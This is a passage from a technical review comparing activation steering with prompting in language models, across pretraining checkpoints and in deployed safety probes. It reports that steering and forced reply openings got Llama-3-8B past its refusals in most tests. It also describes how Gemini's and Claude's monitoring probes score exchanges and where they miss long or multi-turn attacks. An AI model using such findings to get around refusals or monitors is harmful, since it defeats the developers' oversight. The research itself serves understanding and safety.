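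Edits also differ from steering in what they target. A prompt for an angry reply draws on something the model can already do, whereas an edit usually inserts information that contradicts what the model has learned. An edit can fail because the old fact is deeply connected to others, and that failure is little evidence of whether a model that can write angry replies should respond to an anger vector. The ripple results are most relevant to steering when the vector has to supply facts, as in Bas and Novak's attempts to steer models into impersonating public figures.

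### Editing at different points in training

No study seems to have applied ROME or a similar editor to a series of pretraining checkpoints, so nobody knows whether weight editing has a control lag. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment, which tracked edits made in the prompt. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on six passes through Wikipedia and gave its checkpoints prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". They counted an edit as successful if the model continued with "Rome".

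The success rate was already between 58% and 78% at the earliest checkpoint, depending on how often the subject appeared with the true and false answers in the training data. After about one pass through the data, facts became harder to override if the subject and the true answer had often appeared together. For rarer pairs, the success rate fell, partly recovered in the middle of training and fell again at the end. In the final model, the easiest facts to override were those the model had sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly over the course of training.

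The early success may be mere copying, since a model that hasn't yet learned about Paris has no learned preference for it over the city in the prompt. If so, this kind of prompting becomes harder as the model learns, while prompting for a trait such as evil generally became easier. This difference alone could make a lag measured on false facts quite different from one measured on anger.

Other work on checkpoints leaves the question open. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) traces how the components that recall facts develop in OLMo-7B, but does not study attempts to edit those facts. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) trains checkpoints from different stages on new text and concludes that models learn new knowledge less well as pretraining continues. That suggests weight edits might also become harder, but further training changes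 far more of the weights than ROME does.

Running ROME on the checkpoints from Gottesman and colleagues would be a direct test. Success on the edited sentence alone would not tell us much, because the search for v\* could probably make a model output "Rome" even if it has learned nothing about France. It would be more useful to ask about the consequences of the edit at each checkpoint, both after the edit and with the new fact in the prompt.

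## How do prompts and added vectors act differently on the network?

Prompts and steering vectors both change activations while the model runs, but they enter the network in different places. This may partly explain why a model can perform a behavior before steering vectors can control it.

### What a prompt leaves behind

An attention block contains several heads, and each head turns every token's activation into three lists: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head compares that token's query q with the key k of each available token, turns the matches into weights, and returns the weighted average of the values v:

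output = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …) / (a₁ + a₂ + …), where aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

and d is the length of a key.

An instruction to answer angrily leaves a key and a value at each of its tokens, in every head of every layer. These stay available throughout the reply, and each later token draws on them more when its query matches the keys better. Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, an ordinary one with a weight of 1 before normalization and one from the instruction. Where the reply could turn rude, the instruction token's match score is 2, so its weight is e² = 7.4 and it supplies 88% of the head's output. In the middle of a calendar date, the score is −2 and it supplies only 12%. A steering vector with a fixed coefficient adds the same amount to the activations in both places.

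Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured this unevenness. They ran a model over the same reply with and without the steering prompt and subtracted the activations. In Llama-3.2-3B, a prompt for sycophancy changed the activations at some tokens strongly and barely changed others, and they saw similar patterns with other traits and models. To imitate this, they made the strength of their vectors depend on the activation:

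h ← h + c·max(0, w·h + b)·v,

where training sets w and b. This is the idea behind A-PSR in the SteerScope comparison.

Steering also seems to use attention differently than prompting does. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered refusal in three models while holding every attention weight at its unsteered value. The vector could still change the information passed between tokens, but not how much weight each token gave the others. Steering performance fell by only 8.83%. A prompt, by contrast, can affect later tokens only if they attend to it.

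This result may not hold for every kind of steering. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports that adding vectors to the queries does redirect attention, and attributes a loss of general ability to that redirection. By contrast, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes adding a vector near the end of a mathematics model, which improved the model's reasoning while largely bypassing attention.

### Copying a prompt's effect at one layer

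If a prompt worked by putting the right activation in one place, copying that activation should work too. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this with prompts containing ten worked examples, such as English words with their Spanish translations. They also made a second version of each prompt, shuffling the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task.

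They then ran the shuffled version and replaced the activation at its last token with the one from the correct version. Doing this at a chosen layer and every later layer made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts. Doing it at the chosen layer alone produced 1.4% of that improvement in a Qwen model and none in a Llama model. One likely reason is that the shuffled examples were still in the prompt, so later layers could draw on them again.

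A function vector added at the same single layer did much better, producing 54% of the improvement in Qwen and 82% in Llama. But it was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the two versions' activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shrank it to that typical length, its effect fell below 2% in both models. The vector therefore didn't work by recreating what the correct prompt does at that layer. They studied only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so the result doesn't show how often this happens.

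A small edit in one place can be enough if training has made the model keep the relevant information there, as in the earlier regression models. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then left the text unchanged but shifted the activation at a written state by the average difference between the activations for two states. On two versions of the task, the model computed its next step from the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind.

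### Steered activations that no prompt can produce

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (April 2026) that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce exactly. The function from prompts to activations is non-surjective, meaning that it doesn't reach every point in the activation space. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length accepts only finitely many prompts, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Whole numbers are similarly isolated on the number line, so adding a random real number to one has zero chance of landing exactly on another.

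Experimenters compute real steering vectors from the model's own activations, so the vectors aren't random. If a vector comes from a single contrast pair, such as an angry text's activation minus a calm text's, adding it to the calm text's activation gives exactly the angry text's activation. The theorem for difference-of-means vectors therefore requires at least two texts on each side.

Its proof treats the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation from some other prompt as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that random initialization has zero probability of producing. Mishra and colleagues therefore only need to construct one choice of weights for which the distance isn't zero. They also prove that a vector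 designed to match another prompt exactly at one token almost surely fails to match it at the next.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The feed-forward blocks use a real-analytic function such as GELU.
- The weights start from random values, and training takes a finite number of steps.
- The contrast texts vary in length, and the texts on one side never all have the same token at the same position.

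Taken literally, the last condition excludes most chat models, because they wrap every prompt in the same opening and closing tokens, but the proof seems to need only a weaker version. The theorem also assumes that activations are exact real numbers, but computers round them. It also doesn't rule out a prompt that comes very close.

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using an algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they instead took the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as it would without steering.

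This doesn't make steering weaker than prompting. Mishra and colleagues see the theorem as favoring steering, which they call a "stronger control channel" because it can reach activations that prompts can't. The proof builds on an earlier result that any two different prompts almost surely produce different activations, so even "Reply angrily" and "Give an angry reply" are not exactly equivalent, though both may produce the same reply.

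In tests on refusal, forcing Llama-3-8B to begin its reply with "Here" got past its refusals 93% of the time, and steering did so 99% of the time, so quite different activations led to similar behavior. In a version of the model trained to withstand disturbances to its activations, the forced opening never worked, but steering still succeeded 91% of the time. These figures count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so they may include useless text.

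### Making one token do a prompt's work

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked when steering can reproduce a prompt's effect on attention. In their simplest case, the prompt adds one token after the user's text, while steering changes the activation of the text's last token.

The attention formula shows how an added vector can match the effect of a prompt token. Suppose that, for some query, the last token of the user's text has weight 1 and value 0, the added prompt token has weight 3 and value 4, and the rest of the context has weight 4 and value 0. The head's output is (3 × 4)/8 = 1.5. Without the prompt token, the output is still (4 × 3)/8 = 1.5 if the last token's weight becomes 1 + 3 = 4 and its value becomes the weighted average of the two tokens' values, (1 × 0 + 3 × 4)/4 = 3. Zhu and Zhu prove that a vector producing such changes exists if some direction in the activation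 changes the token's weight for this query without changing its value, because weight and value can then be set independently.

The steered and prompted outputs can differ when a later token has a different query. If the prompt token's weight for that query is 1 instead of 3, the prompted output becomes 4/6 = 0.67. The steered token still has a value of 3, so even with the correct weight of 2, the output is 6/6 = 1. Exact agreement carries over only to queries that keep the same balance between certain query-key matches. For other queries, Zhu and Zhu show that the error is at most proportional to the query's distance from the set of queries where the outputs agree exactly. Longer prompts and more steered tokens tend to shrink that set, and attention outputs in OLMo 3 7B followed this pattern.

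These results cover one head in one layer, with all other activations held fixed. With several heads, there may be no vector that matches the prompt's effect exactly. A head can return the same output from different activations, so these results do not contradict the theorem by Mishra and colleagues.

A steered token also resembles a prompt token because its altered keys and values remain available in later layers after steering stops. Zhu and Zhu therefore tested "prefix steering". They steered only the last input token, or that token and the next four, and compared this with steering throughout the reply. They used four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five tasks: refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness, and two formats for the final answer to a mathematics problem.

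The short interventions often kept much of the control and did less damage to general knowledge or mathematical accuracy. They even affected the format of final answers that came after long reasoning. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering was better at producing refusals and unboxed answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that an instruction to leave out the box is harder to follow because the models tend to box their answers.

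The advantage over full steering may be somewhat exaggerated. The experiments tested full steering by ordinary vector addition at only four strengths, each ten times the one before, so a strength in between may have worked better. It is also unclear how the effect lasts. In one example, steering a single token made the model begin with "Sorry", and that word alone might have been enough to keep it refusing.

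### Is a badly estimated vector to blame?

If the control shortfall comes from a bad estimate of the direction, a better direction should reduce it even when the layer and type of push stay the same. Heyman and Vandeputte made nearly this comparison. They trained vectors to make steered activations resemble prompted ones, then adjusted the strength until the steered text was as coherent as the prompted text. The table shows average scores out of 100 for evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

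| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer, strength varies by token | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, strength varies by token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

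Training the direction closed 30% to 46% of the gap between the difference of means and the prompt. The trained vectors acted on both the question and the reply, while the difference of means acted only on the reply, but Heyman and Vandeputte found that this mattered little. Adding vectors at every layer instead of one helped even more. Varying the strength by token was useful in a single layer but made little difference with vectors in every layer, perhaps because later layers can redistribute the effect of a constant strength to the tokens where it is useful.

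For these traits, the shortfall nearly disappeared at equal coherence. But the trained vectors had an advantage over the prompt they copied, because Heyman and Vandeputte trained them only on replies in which the prompt had worked.

Poor wording of the training texts is a less likely cause, since none of the seven prompt formats was clearly better than the others. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that the formats often produced vectors pointing in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet every format moved between 29% and 43% of inputs the wrong way, and behaviors that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard to steer with the others. Sample size is also an unlikely cause, since about 150 pairs were enough to settle the direction for most behaviors and the thesis used 250.

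This doesn't rule out the estimation method as a cause, however. The thesis computed all its vectors as differences of means, and a trained vector might have done better on the same behaviors.

A different direction is not always worse. Cheng and colleagues compared refusal vectors built by three methods and found that they worked through largely the same connections in the network, even though the cosine similarities between them were only 0.10 to 0.42.

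### Does the behavior need more than one direction?

The thesis concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple for many behaviors, which the model may represent nonlinearly. Its main evidence is how much the activation differences vary from pair to pair. If they all pointed the same way, their average vector would be about as long as a typical difference. But differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. A typical difference was about twice as long as the average vector for the most steerable behaviors, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. The model might represent a behavior along several directions, but a weak signal mixed with irrelevant variation would produce the same result.

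Testing whether a flat boundary can separate the two kinds of activation could help settle this. In the thesis, classifiers trained to find such boundaries separated the activations almost perfectly, even for a hard-to-steer behavior. But they were evaluated on the same 1,000 activations used to train them, so, as with Crystal, near-perfect separation means little.

Vectors from different kinds of prompt succeeded on different inputs, and for some pairs, success was negatively correlated across inputs. Each vector may therefore capture a different part of the behavior. If so, an intervention that can choose among several directions should succeed on inputs where the best single trained vector fails, without causing more side effects. If it didn't, the case for several directions would be much weaker.

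For several formatting instructions, Heyman and Vandeputte found that training one direction per layer to copy the prompt's activations barely reduced the error. They suggest using more directions but did not test this. Some of these instructions also specify a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single reusable vector can't supply.

Steering along a single direction can work much better when its strength varies by token. In Gemma-2-9B, a vector trained for one layer and added at constant strength led the model to follow 13.4% of the formatting instructions, hardly more than the 11.4% without steering. When the strength could vary by token, still along a single direction, the figure rose to 66.1%. Prompting reached 85.7%. Heyman and Vandeputte did not tune the constant vector's strength in this test, which may have lowered its score. But the difference is large enough that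 much of the apparent need for several directions may instead be a need to vary the strength by token.

### Does steering push activations out of range?

A vector could also point the right way but have to be so long that it damages the text before it has the desired effect. The function vectors in the study by Shih and colleagues did have to be lengthened, because they did nothing at their natural scale. The added length also made some of the effects less specific. In Llama, only the vector for the right task worked at that length, but in Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well.

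Steering can still work when it produces unusual activations. When Heyman and Vandeputte added a vector at one layer, the activations there ended up farther from the prompted ones than they were without steering. In later layers, the activations moved back toward the prompted ones, and steering partly worked. Mishra and colleagues' theorem doesn't help separate harmless departures from harmful ones, because its version for random vectors holds however short the vector is.

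A direct test would keep the direction fixed and change only how the added vector is distributed, for instance over more layers or fewer tokens. If control stayed the same and side effects fell as activations returned to their usual range, the direction was good enough and the problem was the vector's size. Prefix steering comes close to this test, but Zhu and Zhu did not measure how far activations were from their usual range.

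Measuring only that range could also suggest the wrong cause, because a poorly estimated direction requires a larger push. If a vector has a cosine of 0.3 with the best direction, it must be 3.3 times as long to move the activation equally far along that direction. It then moves the activation 3.2 times as far sideways as along the best direction.

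## How could the gap be measured fairly?

Neither of the two pretraining studies measured prompting, probing and steering under the same conditions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues came closer by recording both a prompted pass rate and a steering effect at every checkpoint. But they used different questions for the two measurements, did not use probes, and steered each trait at one layer with one scaled coefficient throughout OLMo's training. Most of a fairer protocol can come from studies of finished models.

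### What to measure at each checkpoint

Suppose the behavior is anger again. The experimenter divides a set of neutral questions into three groups: one for building vectors and training probes, one for choosing settings, and one for the final test. Raj used this kind of split and changed nothing after seeing the test results. At each checkpoint, the experimenter takes three measurements on the test questions:

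- Prompted success is the share of replies that are both angry and coherent when text before the question asks for anger.
- Steering success is the same share when the input contains only the question and the experimenter adds a vector.
- Probe accuracy is how well a probe separates angry from calm replies to these questions. People or another model should write these replies in advance, because an early checkpoint may not produce any angry text for the probe to read.

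One judge should score all the replies, with no information about which method produced them. The choice of judge can change the result. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, one of the evil vectors for OLMo raised scores on dialogue prompts by 18.8 points. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the increase was about 46 points, although the new vector pointed in almost the same direction as the first. If success required a 30-point increase, steering would fail with the first judge and succeed with the second.

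Human raters agreed with the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, 91% of the time, but each comparison paired a text that the judge had scored below 20 with one it had scored above 70. These comparisons don't test whether the judge can tell a 45 from a 55, which is what matters if replies need a score of 50 to pass.

The coherence requirement can change which vector looks best. On prompts about Alex's character, a vector built from character descriptions raised OLMo's evil score by 11.2 points, and one built from stories raised it by 7.7. The replies averaged 58.7 for coherence with the first vector and 78.2 with the second. If only coherent replies counted, the second vector might do better.

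### Equal search for prompts and vectors

Steering has more settings to adjust than prompting, so researchers can easily search harder for a good vector than for a good prompt. Bas and Novak tried steering coefficients from 1 to 20 but used a single prompt template. The opposite mistake is to write a careful prompt and compare it with a vector at one untested strength.

Raj found a search method that tests fairly few settings. The first pass tried every layer at one strength in each direction, and the second tried several strengths in the nine layers around the best one. If the experimenter only wants to increase a behavior, this takes 59 settings in a 32-layer model, 32 in the first pass and 27 new ones in the second. Prompting should then get about 60 candidate prompts, each tested on as many replies as each setting. The prompts should also differ in format. For the finished OLMo base model,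 72% of the pairs of evil and harmless texts passed the filters when the prompts described Alex's character, 28% when they used stories, and 14% when they used dialogue.

The experimenter should repeat both searches at every checkpoint and express each coefficient as a fraction of the typical activation length, as in the OLMo study. The candidate vectors should include some from later checkpoints or other text, so the test can detect steering that works before prompting.

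The winning settings need a fresh test because the best of many noisy results is partly due to luck. Suppose an experimenter tests 60 settings on 50 replies each, and every setting has a true success rate of 20%. The standard error is 5.7 percentage points, and if the errors are independent, the best setting will appear to succeed about 33% of the time. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a mild form of this problem in SteerScope, where they chose each method's strength on the same prompts they used for its main scores.

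### Vectors that should have no effect

The protocol also needs the two controls used for OLMo, random directions and vectors built from shuffled labels, both the same length as the real vector. Raj used 20 vectors of each kind for every setting tested. A third kind of control was a random vector whose strength was adjusted until it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. Each kind of control had an average effect close to zero. If a vector is no better than 20 random ones, it has a 1 in 21 chance of beating them all.

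Controls can also show that the unsteered model is a poor baseline. In most of the comparisons for sycophancy in OLMo, random and shuffled vectors lowered the score. Part of the real vector's effect therefore offset this general loss, so comparing it only with the unsteered model would understate the direction's own contribution.

### Formulas for lag and shortfall

Let T_prompt(θ) be the first checkpoint at which prompted success reaches a threshold θ and stays there, as a percentage of training. T_steer(θ) is the same for steering. The control lag is

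L(θ) = T_steer(θ) − T_prompt(θ).

The gap is positive if prompting works first and negative if steering does. Requiring results to stay above the threshold prevents one lucky checkpoint from setting the onset. This requirement would have mattered for sycophancy in OLMo, where steering passed the significance test, failed it and then passed again.

For the shortfall, let d be the largest side effect that the experimenter will accept. P(d) is the success rate of the best prompt within that limit, and S(d) is the success rate of the best steering setting within it. The control shortfall is

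G(d) = P(d) − S(d).

Suppose the best prompt succeeds 85% of the time with a side effect of 0.03 on some scale, and no other prompt does better, even with a larger side effect. Steering succeeds 60% of the time with a side effect of 0.03 and 80% of the time with 0.10. The shortfall is then 25 percentage points if side effects are limited to 0.03, but only 5 points if the limit is 0.10. A single figure for the shortfall therefore means little unless the side-effect limit is reported with it.

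The measure of side effects has to work for weak models too. If a checkpoint is already guessing on a mathematics test, its score can barely fall, so even a destructive vector would look harmless. Perplexity on ordinary text, which rises as a model predicts the text less well, is a better measure because it can always get worse. Perplexity rose by 6.6% on average at the settings Raj chose for the 3-point budget.

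SteerScope's average can hide a serious loss on one test, especially since Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on other tests. Applying the limit to each test separately, as Raj did, avoids this problem.

### An invented example of control lag

The numbers in this table are invented. They show the percentage of a model's replies that are both angry and coherent at ten checkpoints. For one steering column, the experimenter used a fixed raw coefficient. For the other, they tuned the layer and the norm-scaled coefficient at each checkpoint.

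| Training completed | Prompting | Steering, fixed coefficient | Steering, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 2 | 12 |
| 20% | 55 | 4 | 35 |
| 30% | 65 | 8 | 52 |
| 40% | 72 | 15 | 58 |
| 50% | 78 | 24 | 63 |
| 60% | 82 | 38 | 67 |
| 70% | 85 | 54 | 70 |
| 80% | 87 | 66 | 72 |
| 90% | 89 | 72 | 74 |
| 100% | 90 | 74 | 75 |

With a threshold of 50%, prompting starts to work at 20% of training. Steering with the fixed coefficient starts to work at 70%, a lag of 70 − 20 = 50 points. Steering with a tuned coefficient starts to work at 30%, a lag of 30 − 20 = 10 points. The model is the same in both cases, so 40 of the original 50 points came from using a fixed coefficient. The two steering columns are nearly equal by the end of training, so testing only the finished model would not have revealed this effect.

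Even the remaining 10-point lag is uncertain. Prompting could have passed the threshold at any time between the 10% and 20% checkpoints, and tuned steering at any time between 20% and 30%, so the true lag could be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 20 points. More checkpoints between 10% and 30% would narrow this range.

The lag with tuning also depends on the threshold. It is 20 points at a threshold of 60% and 30 points at 70%. At 80%, prompting succeeds from 60% of training onward but steering never does, so we know only that the lag is more than 40 points. The lag grows with the threshold because steering levels off below prompting, so a study should report L(θ) at several thresholds.

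### How a pass mark can create a jump

The success rate depends on a second threshold, which is how angry a reply must be to count. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the average anger score rises by one point for every 1% of training, that scores follow a bell curve, and that a reply passes if it scores at least 50 out of 100. The pass rate then depends on how much individual replies vary around the average.

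| Training completed | Average score | Pass rate, standard deviation 10 | Pass rate, standard deviation 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 2% | 25% |
| 40% | 40 | 16% | 37% |
| 50% | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60 | 84% | 63% |
| 70% | 70 | 98% | 75% |

When replies are similar to one another, the pass rate rises from 2% to 98% in less than half of training, even though the average grows steadily. When replies vary more, the same growth in the average raises the pass rate more gradually.

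A pass mark can also hide a real jump. If every steered reply scored 55 for the first 60% of training and 95 afterward, the pass rate would be 100% throughout with a pass mark below 55, but would jump from 0% to 100% with a pass mark of 60.

A difference in the spread of scores can create a lag between two abilities that grow together. Suppose prompted replies have a standard deviation of 10, steered replies have one of 30, and their averages are equal at every checkpoint. If success means that 80% of replies pass, prompting succeeds at about 58% of training and steering at about 75%. This 17-point lag may be worth knowing about, but it arises because steered replies are less consistent, while average anger grows equally under both methods. A study should publish the average scores and their spread next to the pass rates so that readers can distinguish a difference in consistency from a delay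 in growth.

### Predicting steerability from the output layer

Repeating these searches for every behavior at 20 or more checkpoints would take a lot of computation, so a cheap score that predicted where steering works would be useful. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposed one in April. It relies on the logit lens, which takes an activation from an intermediate layer and applies the model's final step to it, as if no other layers remained. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. The linear-accessibility score of a layer is

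A(layer) = (prompts whose correct next token ranks first) / (all prompts).

For example, one set of 180 prompts had "Europe" or "Asia" as the correct next word. In Gemma-2-2B, the right word ranked first for about 74 of them at the best layer, so the score was 0.41. Steering with a difference of means raised the probability of the target word by up to 0.20. For prompts about whether something was ancient or modern, both the score and the steering effect were zero.

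Billa compared the best layer's score with the largest steering effect for 23 or 24 such concepts in each of five models with about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The rank correlations were between 0.86 and 0.91. This is because the final step is roughly linear, so adding a vector to an activation adds that vector's own token scores to the output. If the direction for a concept doesn't favor the right word, adding it won't help. For instance, the word "odd" had a score that ranked below 13,000th for the direction for odd and even numbers, and steering with that direction had almost no effect.

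Some of this agreement comes from concepts like ancient and modern, where neither measure shows an effect. Among concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the five models but was at least 0.84 in the other three. The agreement also depended on using very uniform concepts, with two possible answers each and similar wording. Across a more varied set, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.

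Billa also applied the score to models of different sizes from the Pythia family:

| Parameters | Concepts scoring above 0.1 | Average steering effect | Correlation between score and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 5 of 23 | 0.011 | 0.42 |
| 410 million | 6 of 23 | 0.038 | 0.71 |
| 1 billion | 7 of 23 | 0.022 | 0.68 |
| 2.8 billion | 9 of 23 | 0.030 | 0.86 |
| 6.9 billion | 9 of 23 | 0.037 | 0.86 |

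The paper calls the concepts in the second column steerable, but it counts them using the score rather than measured steering results. That count rises steadily with model size, yet steering worked as well in the 410-million-parameter model as in the largest one. The score also predicted steering success least well in the smallest model, so it may be unreliable on early checkpoints, which are often just as limited.

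The score would be hard to apply to anger, which has no single correct next word. It was also zero through most of each network's depth, including the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, where steering toward particular words did nothing. But middle layers were often the best place to steer sycophancy and similar behaviors in Raj's models. For refusal, Billa instead measured how well a direction separates harmful from harmless prompts. This measure correlated at 0.945 with the steering effect across eight layers, but the experiment covered only one behavior in one small model.

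### Why do studies of separability disagree?

Of the separation measures in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, from September 2026, the best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (V⁺ + V⁻),

where μ is the difference of means, and V⁺ and V⁻ are the total variances of the positive and negative activations, summed over all dimensions. In the toy data on anger from the first section, μ was (2, 0), so ‖μ‖² = 4. The total variance was 0.75 on each side, which gives an SNR of 4/1.5 = 2.7. If the irrelevant second number had ten times the variance, the total would be 5.25 on each side and the SNR would fall to 0.38.

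Across 38 multiple-choice datasets, the SNR correlated with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. The correlation was still 0.74 after the researchers controlled for either the dataset or the layer. They suggest that a high SNR means the difference of means has found the right direction. In artificial data with a known true direction, the SNR correlated at 0.91 with how closely μ matched that direction.

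Vector length could explain part of the correlation between SNR and steerability. The study measures steerability as the change in the model's preference per unit of steering strength. If the vectors aren't rescaled to a common length, a longer one changes the activations more at each strength and also has a higher SNR. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the average cosine between μ and the individual differences predicted steerability nearly as well as SNR did, and it doesn't depend on length.

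Bas and Novak found no such relationship among their 50 behaviors. The correlation between vector separation and steering success was −0.045, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a correlation like those in the September study would almost certainly have shown up. But the two studies measured quite different things.

| | September 2026 study | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Distance between the averages, relative to the spread | Difference between the two sides, ignoring the spread |
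| Outcome | Change in preference between two fixed answers | Judge's rating of free text |
| Scope | Many layers in six models | One layer in one model |

Ignoring the spread among examples could explain much of the disagreement. A large difference between the averages may come from a strong signal or from a few noisy examples. When Bas and Novak built vectors from more examples, the difference shrank but steering improved. Longer vectors may also do more harm. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa found a correlation of 0.96 between a vector's length and how much it disturbed predictions on unrelated prompts. This harm might not show up when the model chooses between two answers, but it could ruin free text.

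Bas and Novak describe their predictor once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores between the two sets of examples. If they used the second, their result is not evidence about activations. Their outcome was the average trait score with steering, and they apparently didn't subtract the model's unsteered score. An agreeable model would then score highly for agreeableness even if the steering vector had no effect.

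Researchers could settle the disagreement by computing the SNR for the 50 behaviors and comparing it with the change in judged free text at equal coherence. Until then, separability is a reasonable guide to how well difference-of-means steering works on multiple-choice questions, but not to how steering will affect the text a model writes.

### Testing predictors across checkpoints

The ID score seems to be the only one of these predictors that anyone has compared with steering across pretraining checkpoints. Only two of the four datasets that She and colleagues used to test it were informative. The evidence for the SNR comes from fully trained models, which Billa compared across sizes.

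A score that predicts steering success in finished models may not be as informative during training. Almost everything improves during training, so any score that rises will correlate with steering success. The linear-accessibility score has a further problem, because it closely follows whether the model answers correctly. In Gemma-2-2B, it was between 0.47 and 0.95 on prompts that the model answered correctly and never above 0.17 on the others. At an early checkpoint, it might therefore add little information beyond prompted success, and it would tend to predict that steering and prompting start to work at the same time.

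The SNR has the same weakness as the ID score. It depends on the vector the experimenter is about to test, so it can't reveal a better one.

A useful predictor would have to identify which of several behaviors becomes steerable first more accurately than a ranking by prompted success does. The OLMo checkpoints would allow a small trial, since the evil trait became steerable long before humor did. Four traits are too few for a convincing test, but the same procedure would work with the 38 multiple-choice datasets.

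## What does the gap mean for monitoring and controlling unsafe behavior?

A developer might use a model's activations to detect unsafe behavior, to suppress it, or to test whether the model can produce it. Problems with steering affect each use differently.

Detection only requires reading the activations. If a probe reliably distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones, the developer can refuse the dangerous ones or pass them to a person without steering the model. So a steering vector's failure to change a behavior is not evidence against a probe that detects it. But an accurate probe doesn't give the developer a way to correct the behavior. In the clinical triage study, steering left most of the missed hazards uncorrected even though the probe was nearly perfect.

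Suppression is where a control shortfall matters most, because the developer needs the intervention to work on nearly every input without ruining the replies.

Capability testing is vulnerable to both lag and shortfall. Suppose a developer steers a model toward a dangerous ability and nothing happens. How reassuring that is depends on how often steering brings out abilities that a model does have. If the developer started out thinking the ability was as likely to be present as absent, and steering reveals such abilities 40% of the time, the probability that the model has the ability falls from 50% to

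0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%.

If steering reveals them 90% of the time, the probability falls to about 9%. The developer can estimate that rate by steering toward similar abilities the model is known to have. A control lag makes the rate lower at early checkpoints, so a test that used only steering would give a late warning. Prompting can fail too, as it did with the small blue circles, so a careful test would try both, and probably fine-tuning.

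### Probes in deployed models

Google and Anthropic have both published accounts of probes built for their deployed models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts failed on very long ones.

The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request of 100 tokens sits inside 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, and each token in the request scores 10 while each code token scores −1. The average is about −1, so the probe misses the request. Taking the highest score instead would catch it, but then any one of the 900,000 harmless tokens could cause a false alarm. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues average the scores within windows of ten tokens and take the highest average.

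| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The chosen probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same job, missed 14%. Consulting Flash only when the probe was uncertain gave a lower overall error than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. These findings informed the probes that Google deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

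Anthropic's design is similar. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout every exchange, looking for help with weapons such as chemical and biological ones. When its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

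In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5,500 of every 100,000 exchanges (5.5%), and the whole system flagged 50 (0.05%) for refusal.

Neither company relied on the probe to change what the model writes. An invented example shows why blocking can be more attractive than steering. Suppose 100 of 100,000 exchanges are harmful, and a probe flags 90 of them along with 5% of the harmless ones. Steering prevents the harm in 60% of harmful exchanges, flagged or not, and spoils 10% of harmless replies. Among the flagged exchanges, a second classifier classifies 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones as harmful.

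| Response | Harmful exchanges stopped, out of 100 | Harmless exchanges spoiled or blocked, out of 99,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Steer every exchange | 60 | 9,990 |
| Steer flagged exchanges | 54 | about 500 |
| Block flagged exchanges | 90 | 4,995 |
| Block if the second classifier agrees | 81 | about 50 |

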